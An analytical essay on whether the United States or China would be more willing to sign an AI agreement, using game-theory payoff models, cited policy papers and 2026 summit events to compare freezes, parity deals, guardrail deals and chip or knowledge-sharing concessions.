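# Which side is more likely to want a US-China AI agreement: leads, time horizons and fear of losing control

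## What a US-China AI agreement could be and what it means to want one

A US-China AI agreement would have both governments accept some commitment about how they build or use artificial intelligence. The United States is ahead in frontier AI, the most capable current systems, which makes it the leading side and China the trailing side. Beijing prefers to present the two as peers. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun described them as "two leading AI powers" that need to work together on governance. Private companies build most of the AI in the United States, but only governments can sign or enforce a treaty.

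The question became practical in 2026. In April the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, treats that announcement as the turning point in the effort to restart talks between the two governments. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue in May and to a channel for reporting AI incidents in September. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) judges the results of an earlier round of talks, held in Geneva in 2024, to be modest, the most significant being a joint position by Presidents Biden and Xi against giving AI control of nuclear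 weapons.

### Kinds of agreement

The least ambitious kind of agreement is an incident hotline, a standing line for one government to warn the other of a serious AI accident or attack. The United States and China agreed to such a channel in September 2026. It does not limit what either side builds, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other.

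An agreement could also cover shared safety practices. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two governments to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). MacCarthy and Schonander would limit such exchanges to a few technical risks, namely AI that helps with cyberattacks, AI that makes biological, chemical or nuclear weapons easier to build, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. They borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, in which each side adopts tests without making them conditional on the other's promise to do the same. The industry analyst Paul Triolo, whom they cite but disagree with, would go further and have the governments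 define red lines in areas such as AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and autonomous military escalation.

Limits on computing power or training are a larger step, because each side would give up something it could otherwise have built. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so an agreement could cap the chips a country's developers use or the computation used to train any single model. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has proposed agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". MacCarthy and Schonander reject this goal as arms control under another name.

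The most ambitious proposal is a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to adopt one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) proposes a treaty restricted to the development of superintelligence, with separate agreements for military drones or cyberwarfare systems, arguing that a treaty covering all AI would be unworkable. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" of 2026 is a dialogue about AI, which is how Xinhua reported it in *Urgent* (2026). Neither government has announced talks on a moratorium.

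Which side an agreement suits depends more on how it affects the gap between the two countries than on how ambitious it is. Suppose, with invented figures, that American developers have ten million advanced chips and Chinese developers have four million. A deal that held both countries at those numbers would be a freeze, since it keeps the present gap. A deal that capped both at four million, or let China build up to ten million while the United States stood still, would be a parity deal, which gives both sides an equal position. If both kept buying chips as before but agreed to run the same containment tests before switching on a new model, that would be a guardrail deal, which lowers a shared danger without changing who is ahead. Hotlines and shared safety practices are nearly always guardrail deals. A cap on computing power can be a freeze or a parity deal, depending on the numbers negotiators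 set.

### Talks, agreements and prices

Governments often want talks without wanting an agreement. Talks can help officials learn how the other side's experts think and make them less likely to misread a crisis. Bessent said one purpose of the new dialogue is to reduce the risk of such a misreading. MacCarthy and Schonander favour regular meetings only if they do not become a negotiation. They want no treaty, shared norms or exchange of concessions.

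Trump's position in 2026 shows that a leader can agree to some cooperation on AI while resisting new limits on it. At the September summit he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. Two months later, at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders in Shenzhen, he promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). Xi used the Shenzhen meetings to call for safety cooperation and for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, 2026, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*). His call leaves open which limits Beijing would accept on its own developers.

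A request for talks is weak evidence of what a government thinks about its chances, because even a government confident of winning would want a hotline in case something went badly wrong. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators inferred from Washington's interest in an AI summit that the Americans feared China was gaining the upper hand. Some Americans may have feared this, but Washington's interest in a summit is not enough to show it.

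A government may want an agreement but be unwilling to make concessions for it. Those concessions might include admitting foreign inspectors, forgoing a training run, or giving ground on some other issue. The obvious concession for China to ask for is relief from American export controls on advanced chips. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that those controls were not part of the discussion when Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in September. Washington wanted the alert system, but without conceding anything in return. A government in that position can get an agreement only where the other side also wants one without asking for concessions, which is a reason to expect hotlines before caps on computing power.

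### Two games

Two governments may both want an agreement and still fail to get one. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard models of how this happens. In both, each side chooses whether to hold back or to race, which means developing AI as fast as possible without an agreed limit. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, and *The Manhattan Trap* gives them for the stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. The numbers are illustrative, and their order matters more than their exact values.

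| Result for one side | Prisoner's dilemma (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum) | Stag hunt (*The Manhattan Trap*) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races, the other holds back | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back, the other races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if China races. The same reasoning applies to China, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Both would gain from an agreement to hold back, but each would still have a reason to break it as soon as it was signed.

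Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute this picture to people who favour racing, and they dispute it. They first lower the payoff for both countries racing from 2 to 1, to account for the risk of catastrophe. This makes the race worse for both, but each still does better by racing, whether its rival races (1 rather than 0) or holds back (4 rather than 3). Their doubts about the payoff of 4 for racing alone matter more. They argue that a country only slightly ahead may gain no decisive advantage over its rival, because dominance might require a lead of many steps in capability. If the payoff for racing alone falls below 3, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt.

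In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. In the US-China version, Beijing does not want to build superintelligence if it trusts that Washington is not building it, because doing so could cause a war or a loss of control, in which AI acts outside human control and severely harms both states. If Beijing suspects that Washington is building it anyway, it would rather build it too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one results depends on how confident each side is that the other is holding back.

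The payoffs determine how confident a side must be that the other will hold back before it does the same. Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so holding back is better when p exceeds one in nine. If mutual restraint is worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold rises to one in two. *The Manhattan Trap* uses this relationship to argue that verification could be far from perfect and still support a treaty. The argument is valid, but it assumes that racing alone is worth very little, which advocates of racing deny.

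An example in the same paper shows how a government could weigh the dangers differently. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance, which Washington considers equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. By the same arithmetic, such a state would prefer to stop only if an agreement cut the 20 percent risk to below 10 percent.

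The right game may also depend on what the agreement covers. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, pairs races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. If that is right, shared testing methods mainly need reassurance, while caps on computing power need some way to catch and punish cheating. But the match is loose. For the paper, a language model sorted 604 AI risks involving several actors into six types of game, under deliberately inclusive rules, and the average risk fitted three.

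### A yardstick for wanting a deal

Both games give the two sides identical payoffs, so neither can show which side wants an agreement more. A simple comparison can. Treat the total benefit from advanced AI as 1. Under an agreement, a side would hold some part of it, its deal share *a*, and the two deal shares add up to 1. If both sides race and no disaster follows, the side expects to end up with its race share *q*. The disaster risk *d* is the chance, as that side sees it, that racing ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing then brings *q* with probability 1 − *d* and nothing otherwise, so the side wants the deal when

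*a* > (1 − *d*) × *q*.

In a parity deal, *a* is 0.5. A leading side that expects a race share of 0.6 refuses this deal if it puts the disaster risk at 0.1, because racing is then worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. It accepts if it puts the risk at 0.2, because racing is then worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The two options are worth the same at a risk of one in six. The most the side would concede to get the deal is the difference in value between the deal and racing. At a risk of 0.2 that difference is only 0.02, so the side wants the agreement but would refuse it if asked for a modest concession.

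The yardstick is a simplification devised for this comparison, and it generously assumes that the deal removes all risk of disaster. If a 5 percent risk remained, the deal would be worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and the side that accepted at 0.48 would refuse. The yardstick also assumes that both sides keep their word. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a related model to study whether an agreement would hold. In it, two rival blocs can join an agreement or leave it, and a race between them risks a catastrophe that would severely harm both. The agreement is more stable the more it reduces that risk, and the less a bloc improves its chance of winning by leaving first.

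All three quantities are beliefs, and each side has its own. In August 2026 Trump said the United States was leading China "by a lot" (IANS, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026), weeks after Chinese commentators had described an America afraid of falling behind. The shares the two sides expect from a race can add up to more than 1, although their shares of a deal cannot. If Washington and Beijing each expected 0.6 from a race and put the disaster risk at 0.1, each would want more than 0.54 from a deal, and no division of the benefit could satisfy both. If both raised their estimate of the risk to 0.2, each would want only a little more than 0.48, and an even split would be enough.

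## How the terms of a deal favour the side ahead or the side behind

We can use the yardstick to hold both sides' beliefs fixed and change only what a deal gives them. Suppose Washington and Beijing both expect a race to carry a disaster risk of 0.1, with a race share of 0.6 for the United States and 0.4 for China. Racing is then worth 0.54 to the United States (0.9 × 0.6) and 0.36 to China (0.9 × 0.4), and each government wants any deal that gives it more than that.

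A parity deal gives each side a deal share of 0.5. A guardrail deal leaves the race running, so each side's deal share equals its race share. In a freeze, the deal shares depend on today's gap. With the ten million American and four million Chinese chips from the earlier example, the United States holds about 70 percent of the two countries' computing power, and a freeze might give them deal shares of 0.7 and 0.3. The American race share is lower than 0.7 here because China would have some chance of winning a race with fewer chips, through better software or by copying.

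| Terms | US deal share | US gain over racing | China's deal share | China's gain over racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity deal | 0.5 | −0.04 | 0.5 | +0.14 |
| Freeze | 0.7 | +0.16 | 0.3 | −0.06 |
| Guardrail deal | 0.6 | +0.06 | 0.4 | +0.04 |

Beliefs are the same in every row, but the United States refuses parity, China refuses the freeze, and both accept the guardrail deal. The two gains in each row add up to 0.1, the risk of disaster, because when the two sides agree on what a race would bring, a deal's only benefit is avoiding that disaster. The terms determine how much of that benefit each side gets. Both sides accept if the American share is between 0.54 and 0.64.

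That range widens as the risk of disaster grows. At a risk of 0.2, it runs from 0.48 to 0.68, which is wide enough to include parity. At 0.3, it runs from 0.42 to 0.72, and both governments would prefer any of the three deals to a race. Bargaining over terms therefore matters most when the two governments see little danger.

### Parity deals and freezes

Being behind does not by itself make a state want limits on AI. In the table, China gains 0.14 from parity but loses 0.06 from a freeze. Yet American opponents of AI arms control often argue that China wants limits because it is behind. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), for example, argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that China trails in foundation models and the hardware that runs them, so it gains by slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. Their conclusion depends on their other claim, that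 Beijing would ignore the limits while American law enforced them at home. A deal that bound only the United States would be worse for it than any in the table, but because of unequal enforcement rather than the terms.

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, alesziegler tentatively argues that Beijing might accept a ceiling on capabilities if it were equal for both countries, but is unlikely to accept a freeze that kept its own ceiling permanently lower, just as Washington would be unlikely to accept second place. This is a judgment about Chinese leaders, not a report of anything they have said.

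As Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040, with audited data centres and open research in between. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that this gives China access to algorithms, time to catch up and an eventual place near the frontier. Friedman argues that these terms are the most likely to attract Beijing but also the most likely to put off Washington, while a deal that kept a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment.

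Friedman is right that the two sides want opposing terms, but negotiators have more than two options. If deal shares follow computing power, capping the US at six million chips and China at four million would give them shares of 0.6 and 0.4, which both governments would prefer to racing. However, the range of shares both would accept is only 0.1 wide when the risk of disaster is 0.1. A modest disagreement about who would win, or Chinese insistence on formal equality, is enough to eliminate it.

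In Gan's own model, both countries do better with a mutual pause than with a race, assuming each expects half of the strategic control of AI either way. Each country values survival at 1 and full control at a further 4, so survival with half the control is worth 3. A mutual pause carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and development costs of 0.2, which makes it worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A race carries a 40 percent risk and development costs of 0.8, which makes it worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of the 1.5 gain from pausing, and lower development costs account for the other 0.6.

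Unequal shares hardly change this. If the leading side expects 0.6 of the control and the trailing side 0.4, the same formula gives gains of 1.62 and 1.38. Both gain because Gan assumes that a pause preserves the shares a race would have produced, so the freeze works like a guardrail deal. A trailing side that expected to do better in a race than it is doing now would reject that assumption. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control.

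A freeze on AI capability can also favour the trailing side if it lets computing power keep growing. In Gan's example, both countries keep adding computing power during the pause. The trailing side would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the pause at the start, but only 5.74 months if it did so after two years. A leading side that wants to protect its position would therefore want the freeze to cover chips as well as models.

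### Guardrail deals

In a guardrail deal each side keeps its race share, so its gain is *d* × *q*, which is positive whenever there is risk to remove. The gain may still be tiny, because real guardrails remove only part of the risk. If shared containment tests cut the disaster risk from 0.10 to 0.09, the United States gains 0.006 and China gains 0.004. Gains this small are a reason to hold meetings, but neither side would give up much to get them.

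A guardrail deal also has to avoid changing either side's position in the race, which a careless exchange of safety methods could do. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, suggests that the two sides discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix the fault. He would exclude how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data and the specialist knowledge that developers feed into models in fields such as biology. He also wants the US government to work closely with AI companies so that officials don't accidentally give away trade secrets. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude access to American models, policy on open-source AI and export controls from the talks. These exclusions are meant to keep a safety exchange from transferring capability.

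### Whether the leading side would sign an equal treaty

The model of two rival blocs described earlier comes from Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a series on tamper-resistant controls for AI chips. They also applied it to whether states would join an agreement in the first place. Cooperation under an equal agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race safely is worth U(W), which is the value of dominance as a multiple of the value of cooperation. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. P(doom) is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, which is the disaster risk *d* under another name, and P(win) is a side's chance of winning if no catastrophe happens. A side joins when

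U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(win) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie consider 1.5 a reasonable upper limit for U(W). A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10, and a state content to keep what it has would put it near 1. They take P(doom) to be at least 0.1. Their main evidence is a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. They reason that the risk would be higher if countries did not coordinate, and that the survey probably didn't capture lesser catastrophes such as a war between great powers.

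Suppose the leading side has an 80 percent chance of winning and the trailing side has a 20 percent chance, with U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. Racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leading side, which is more than the deal's value of 1, so it refuses the deal. Racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 to the trailing side, so it joins. The leading side would also join if P(doom) rose above one in six, or about 0.17, the point at which racing is worth 1.5 × 5/6 × 0.8 = 1. If P(doom) were above one in three, even a side certain of winning would join.

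Aarne and Petrie conclude that, with plausible values, a side with an 80 percent chance of winning could still find it worthwhile to join. That is correct, but the values in their own example don't give this result. At a 10 percent risk, such a side joins only if it values dominance less than about 1.39 times as much as cooperation.

Other assumptions about the value of winning or losing make the leading side harder to persuade. The table varies these values while keeping the chance of winning at 80 percent and P(doom) at 0.1.

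| Value of winning | Value of losing | Racing, for the leading side | Racing, for the trailing side | Risk above which the leading side joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.08 | 0.27 | 17% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 38% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.17 | 0.63 | 23% |

The second row matches the yardstick, where taking everything is worth twice as much as an even split. The third row tests the assumption that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie themselves doubt this, because a state would probably prefer conquest by other humans to destruction by AI. If losing is worth 0.5, the leading side has less to fear from a race, and the risk needed to persuade it rises from 17 to 23 percent.

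The trailing side joins in every row. At a 10 percent risk it would join even if losing were as good as cooperating, because racing would then be worth 0.9 × (0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.99, less than the 1 it gets from cooperating. So the assumption about losing affects when the leader would sign, but not which side is more willing. The trailing side is so willing because the agreement treats both sides equally, giving it an assured equal position in place of a one-in-five chance of dominance. A model with other terms and a different view of catastrophe can reverse the order, and in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* the leading side is sometimes more willing to pause.

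### Payments from the trailing side

Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the leading side refuses an equal treaty, the trailing side could offer concessions that make the treaty worth more to the leading side. In the first row of the table, the leading side needs an agreement worth slightly more than 1.08, so an equal treaty falls short by 0.08. The trailing side gains 0.73 by joining, so it could make up the shortfall and still benefit. If losing is worth 0.5, the shortfall is 0.17 and the trailing side gains 0.37, which is still enough. Both calculations assume that concessions are worth as much to the leading side as to the trailing side, but real concessions are often worth less to the side that receives them.

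Aarne and Petrie do not say what the concessions would be. China could accept a lower cap on chips than the American one, which would move the deal from parity towards a freeze. It could also admit inspectors to its data centres before the United States did, or make concessions on trade. The advantage of a lower cap is that it lasts as long as the agreement, whereas a trade concession could lapse once the treaty was in force. But Beijing would also find a lower cap the hardest concession to make if alesziegler is right that China will not accept a subordinate position.

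### Sharing knowledge to keep a rival out of the race

A leading side may also have reason to make concessions. It may want a freeze that the trailing side would otherwise refuse, or worry about accidents in the trailing side's laboratories. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when a leading state would share some of its technology to keep a rival out of a dangerous race. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons with it.

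In the model, two states accumulate knowledge of basic AI over many rounds. In each round, each state chooses whether to pay for research, which sometimes brings a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. States benefit from knowledge immediately. They split the benefit of what both know, and the leading state keeps the whole benefit of what only it knows. Any discovery might also produce transformative AI, the model's version of decisive AI. The first state to develop it gains in every later round, and the other state loses.

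Under the bargain, the trailing state stops its research, and the leading state hands over one older piece of knowledge each time it makes a discovery, so the gap between them stays the same size. If the trailing state does any research, or the leading state withholds knowledge it owes, the agreement ends and both race from then on. The leading state does not have to share transformative AI when it reaches it. The trailing state therefore gives up transformative AI but receives a steady supply of tested technology without the expense of research. The leading state is sure to reach transformative AI first, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

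#### How the size of the gap matters

A trailing state that is far enough behind may take this bargain, or give up without one, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. In their model, this happens when basic AI brings small benefits, because a state with almost no chance of winning then has little reason to pay for research. It can also happen when the benefits are somewhat larger, if accidents are so harmful that the leading state will keep sharing technology to prevent them, however far ahead it is.

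When basic AI is more valuable, the trailing state will do research even if it has no real hope of winning, because the basic AI it gains makes the research worthwhile. The leading state will then share only if its rival is close enough to threaten it, and the trailing state will give up the prize only if it is not too close to winning. Both agree when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

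In one of their numerical examples, the two states agree only when the gap between them is exactly two discoveries. Research costs 1 per round, and each advance brings benefits of 0.9 per round. Reaching transformative AI first is worth 1 per round, and coming second means a loss of 4 per round. If the trailing state is one discovery behind, it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leading state prefers not to share. Other values allow agreement over a wider range of gaps.

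In the model, higher stakes can make agreement easier. When the harm from coming second falls from 4 to 1, the bargain fails whatever the gap between the two states. The trailing state would then give up the prize even if it were close behind, but the leading state has less to fear from a race and keeps its discoveries to itself. Higher stakes give the leading state a reason to share its discoveries with a rival that is some way behind. But if basic AI is valuable enough, no deal is possible at any gap.

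These results explain why a long American lead would not necessarily make a deal more likely. China might become more willing, but the United States would have less reason to offer it anything. The results do not show where the two countries stand, because nobody knows how many of the model's discoveries correspond to a lead of several months.

#### Why knowledge can work where cash fails

Stafford and Trager also consider a leading state that offers its rival money instead of knowledge. A single large payment fails because the rival can take it and carry on racing. Regular payments can fail too. While the trailing state does no research and receives no technology, it falls further behind, until it can no longer race effectively and the leading state can stop paying. The trailing state foresees this and plans to resume its research just before that point. The leading state foresees that and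 plans to stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier date, so neither has a reason to begin.

Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the trailing state close enough to the frontier to return to the race, and that threat gives the leading state a reason to keep sharing. A sharing deal can succeed where a cash deal would fail if discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. The gap would soon widen under a cash deal, while a sharing deal could last a long time. In other cases only cash works. Slow discoveries help a cash deal because payments can continue for a long time before the leading state has an incentive to stop.

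A deal to share knowledge can hold even if one state can hide some of its work. In one extension of the model, the trailing state can do research that the leading state cannot see. The deal can still hold if transformative AI is many rounds away, or if accidents are so likely or harmful that secret research is not worth the risk. In another extension, the leading state can hide its discoveries, so it shares one piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule instead of after each success. This arrangement can also hold for some parameter values, but a run of bad luck can end it because the trailing state cannot tell whether the leader has nothing to share or is cheating.

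Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on transferring nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states, including several that American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, objected to a system with permanent haves and have-nots. The final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Some historians doubt that the United States intended this as a trade, but Stafford and Trager show that the offer was essential to winning their support.

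China's position differs from that of the states that gave up nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers already had their weapons when they asked others not to build them, whereas the United States would be asking its closest rival to stop before either had won. China can also get some American knowledge without a deal. In Gan's example, the spread of ideas from the leading side accounts for 81 percent of the trailing side's initial progress, though this figure follows from assumptions about the lead and the catch-up time, and nobody has measured it. The more China can learn without a deal, the less it gains from an American promise to share knowledge and the less it would lose if the sharing stopped.

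### Chips or market access in return for restraint

Singer opposes what he calls a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease its export controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. Sebastian Mallaby, an economics writer at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more sympathetic to a bargain. In an interview with The Wire China, he discussed his argument that the export controls have failed and that the two countries should reach an AI safety agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear weapons.

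Mallaby described a version of this in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a 2026 podcast with Chris McGuire. He worries most about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. He would use a "carrot" to persuade China that limiting these models is in its interest. The two countries would then supply AI to others on condition that they accept the same limits, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear power.

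McGuire replied that the two governments could cooperate on a shared danger without the United States giving its main rival the most important input to AI. He also doubted that such a deal would last. China has more energy and more data, and might put AI to use faster. If the United States supplied the chips as well, it could fall behind and would then have to trust China to keep the agreement. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, similarly argued in May 2026 that the main task for the United States and its allies is to avoid squandering their computing lead.

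The yardstick can make McGuire's objection more exact. China refuses the freeze because it gives China only 0.3, while racing is worth 0.36. If Washington adds enough chips to move the deal shares to 0.62 for the United States and 0.38 for China, both governments prefer the deal to a race. But the chips would remain in Chinese data centres if the deal collapsed, so they also improve China's prospects in a race. If they raise its race share from 0.4 to 0.5, racing becomes worth 0.45 to China, and a deal share of 0.38 is no longer enough. China could then ask for more, and the United States would be in a weaker position to refuse, because its smaller lead would have reduced the value of racing to it from 0.54 to 0.45.

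The effect could be large. McGuire estimated in the same podcast that Huawei, China's leading AI chip maker, would produce at most about 4 percent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026. Depending on how many China bought, sales of one advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, could provide roughly as much computing power as China produces itself in a year.

Washington could reduce the danger by delivering chips in instalments, each dependent on continued restraint, or by renting out computing power instead of selling hardware. McGuire noted that the United States could in principle shut off Chinese developers who train their models on American cloud services, though it might not know which accounts were theirs. But an arrangement that Washington can easily withdraw is less useful to Beijing. In Stafford and Trager's model, the trailing side can rely on the payments because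 it remains able to race. Renting computing power would give China less of that ability than buying chips would, and Washington could cut off access once China had fallen too far behind to respond.

Market access would change the race less, because tariff cuts do not directly help anyone train a model. China's race share would stay close to 0.4. If lower tariffs were worth 0.07 to China and the United States lost the same amount, the freeze would be worth 0.37 to China and 0.63 to the United States, and both would prefer it to racing. Such concessions resemble the cash transfers that break down in Stafford and Trager's model. In that model, however, the leading side keeps doing research and the gap keeps growing. If a freeze stopped both sides, the leading side would have less reason to withdraw the concessions. Either government could still reverse a trade concession over an unrelated dispute.

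The value of chips as a concession also depends on whether China can get them another way. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites reports of widespread smuggling, some of it allegedly through Malaysia and Singapore. Washington also has less to trade for safety commitments because it has already offered some relief from export controls without asking for restraint in return. In December 2025 Trump announced that American companies could sell high-end chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025).

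Beijing also has reason to doubt any US promise to keep supplying chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* argues that China believes the United States could cut off its access at any time, so it will keep subsidising its own chip industry whatever Washington offers. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) says chip controls were absent from the May summit partly because Beijing felt less urgency about getting relief from them. Chinese developers still want better chips, but Beijing will give up less to get them because it is planning to do without them.

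## Why beliefs about catching up can reverse who wants a deal

China refuses the freeze in the earlier example because both governments expect the American share to fall from 0.7 today to 0.6 by the end of a race. Suppose they both expected it to rise to 0.8 instead, with the terms of the freeze, the present gap and the disaster risk of 0.1 unchanged. Racing would then be worth 0.72 to the United States (0.9 × 0.8) and 0.18 to China (0.9 × 0.2). China would want the freeze, which gives it 0.3, and the United States would refuse it, because the freeze gives it only 0.7.

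### A freeze suits the side that expects to lose ground

This reversal is easiest to see when there is no risk of disaster. Let *s* be the leading side's share today, which a freeze would preserve, and let *q* be the share that both governments expect it to have after a race. The leading side wants the freeze when *s* > *q*. The trailing side would hold 1 − *s* under the freeze and expects 1 − *q* from a race, so it wants the freeze when *q* > *s*. These conditions cannot both be true, so unless both governments expect the gap to stay the same, the side that expects to lose ground wants the freeze and the other does not.

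The size of the lead doesn't affect this result. A leading side with 0.9 that expects to slip to 0.85 wants a freeze, while one with 0.55 that expects to reach 0.6 does not. With no disaster to avoid, a freeze creates nothing new for the two sides to share, so any gain for one side is an equal loss for the other.

A risk of disaster gives both sides a reason to stop racing, so a freeze can suit both if they expect racing to change their shares only slightly. If the United States now has a share of 0.7 and China 0.3, and the disaster risk is 0.1, both governments want the freeze when they expect the American share after a race to be between about 0.67 and 0.78. Below that range, China expects to gain enough from racing to reject the freeze, and above it the United States does. At a risk of 0.2 the range widens to 0.625 to 0.875, and at 0.3 both want the freeze if they expect any American share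 above about 0.57.

The two governments may also disagree about whether the American lead is growing or shrinking. The next table shows all four combinations of their beliefs, again leaving out disaster risk. A growing lead means the American share rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and a shrinking lead means it falls to 0.6. The figures in brackets are what each side thinks it would gain or lose from a freeze.

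| | China expects the lead to grow | China expects the lead to shrink |
|---|---|---|
| US expects the lead to grow | Only China wants the freeze (US −0.1, China +0.1) | Neither wants it (US −0.1, China −0.1) |
| US expects the lead to shrink | Both want it (US +0.1, China +0.1) | Only the US wants it (US +0.1, China −0.1) |

When the forecasts agree, exactly one side wants the freeze, as before. When they differ, both governments refuse if each is optimistic about its own prospects, because each thinks it would be giving up future gains. If both are pessimistic, they both accept, even though neither fears a disaster. That could happen if Washington thought China's supply of energy and engineers would eventually give it an advantage, while Beijing thought the shortage of advanced chips would leave China further and further behind.

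Knowing which country is ahead is therefore not enough to predict which one wants a freeze. A new forecast can suddenly change a government's position on a freeze, even if the draft treaty is the same and no new model has appeared.

### When no division can satisfy both sides

A freeze is only one way to divide the benefits, and other terms may work where it fails. The leading side wants any deal share above (1 − *d*) × *q*, using its own estimate of *q*, and so does the trailing side, using its own. Since the deal shares add up to 1, some division satisfies both only if

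(1 − *d*) × *q* for the leading side + (1 − *d*) × *q* for the trailing side < 1.

If the two governments agree about what a race would bring, their race shares add up to 1 and the left-hand side is 1 − *d*. Any disaster risk above zero then leaves room for some deal, although perhaps not for a freeze. Room for a deal can disappear only when the race shares add up to more than 1, which means the governments' hopes can't both come true.

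Suppose the present position is 0.7 to 0.3, but the leading side expects a race share of 0.8 and the trailing side expects 0.4. Their expectations add up to 1.2.

| Disaster risk | Leading side needs more than | Trailing side needs more than | Leading side's share in a deal both accept | Freeze at 0.7 and 0.3 | Parity deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | None | Both refuse | Leading side refuses |
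| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.64 to 0.68 | Trailing side refuses | Leading side refuses |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.56 to 0.72 | Both accept | Leading side refuses |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.48 to 0.76 | Both accept | Both accept |

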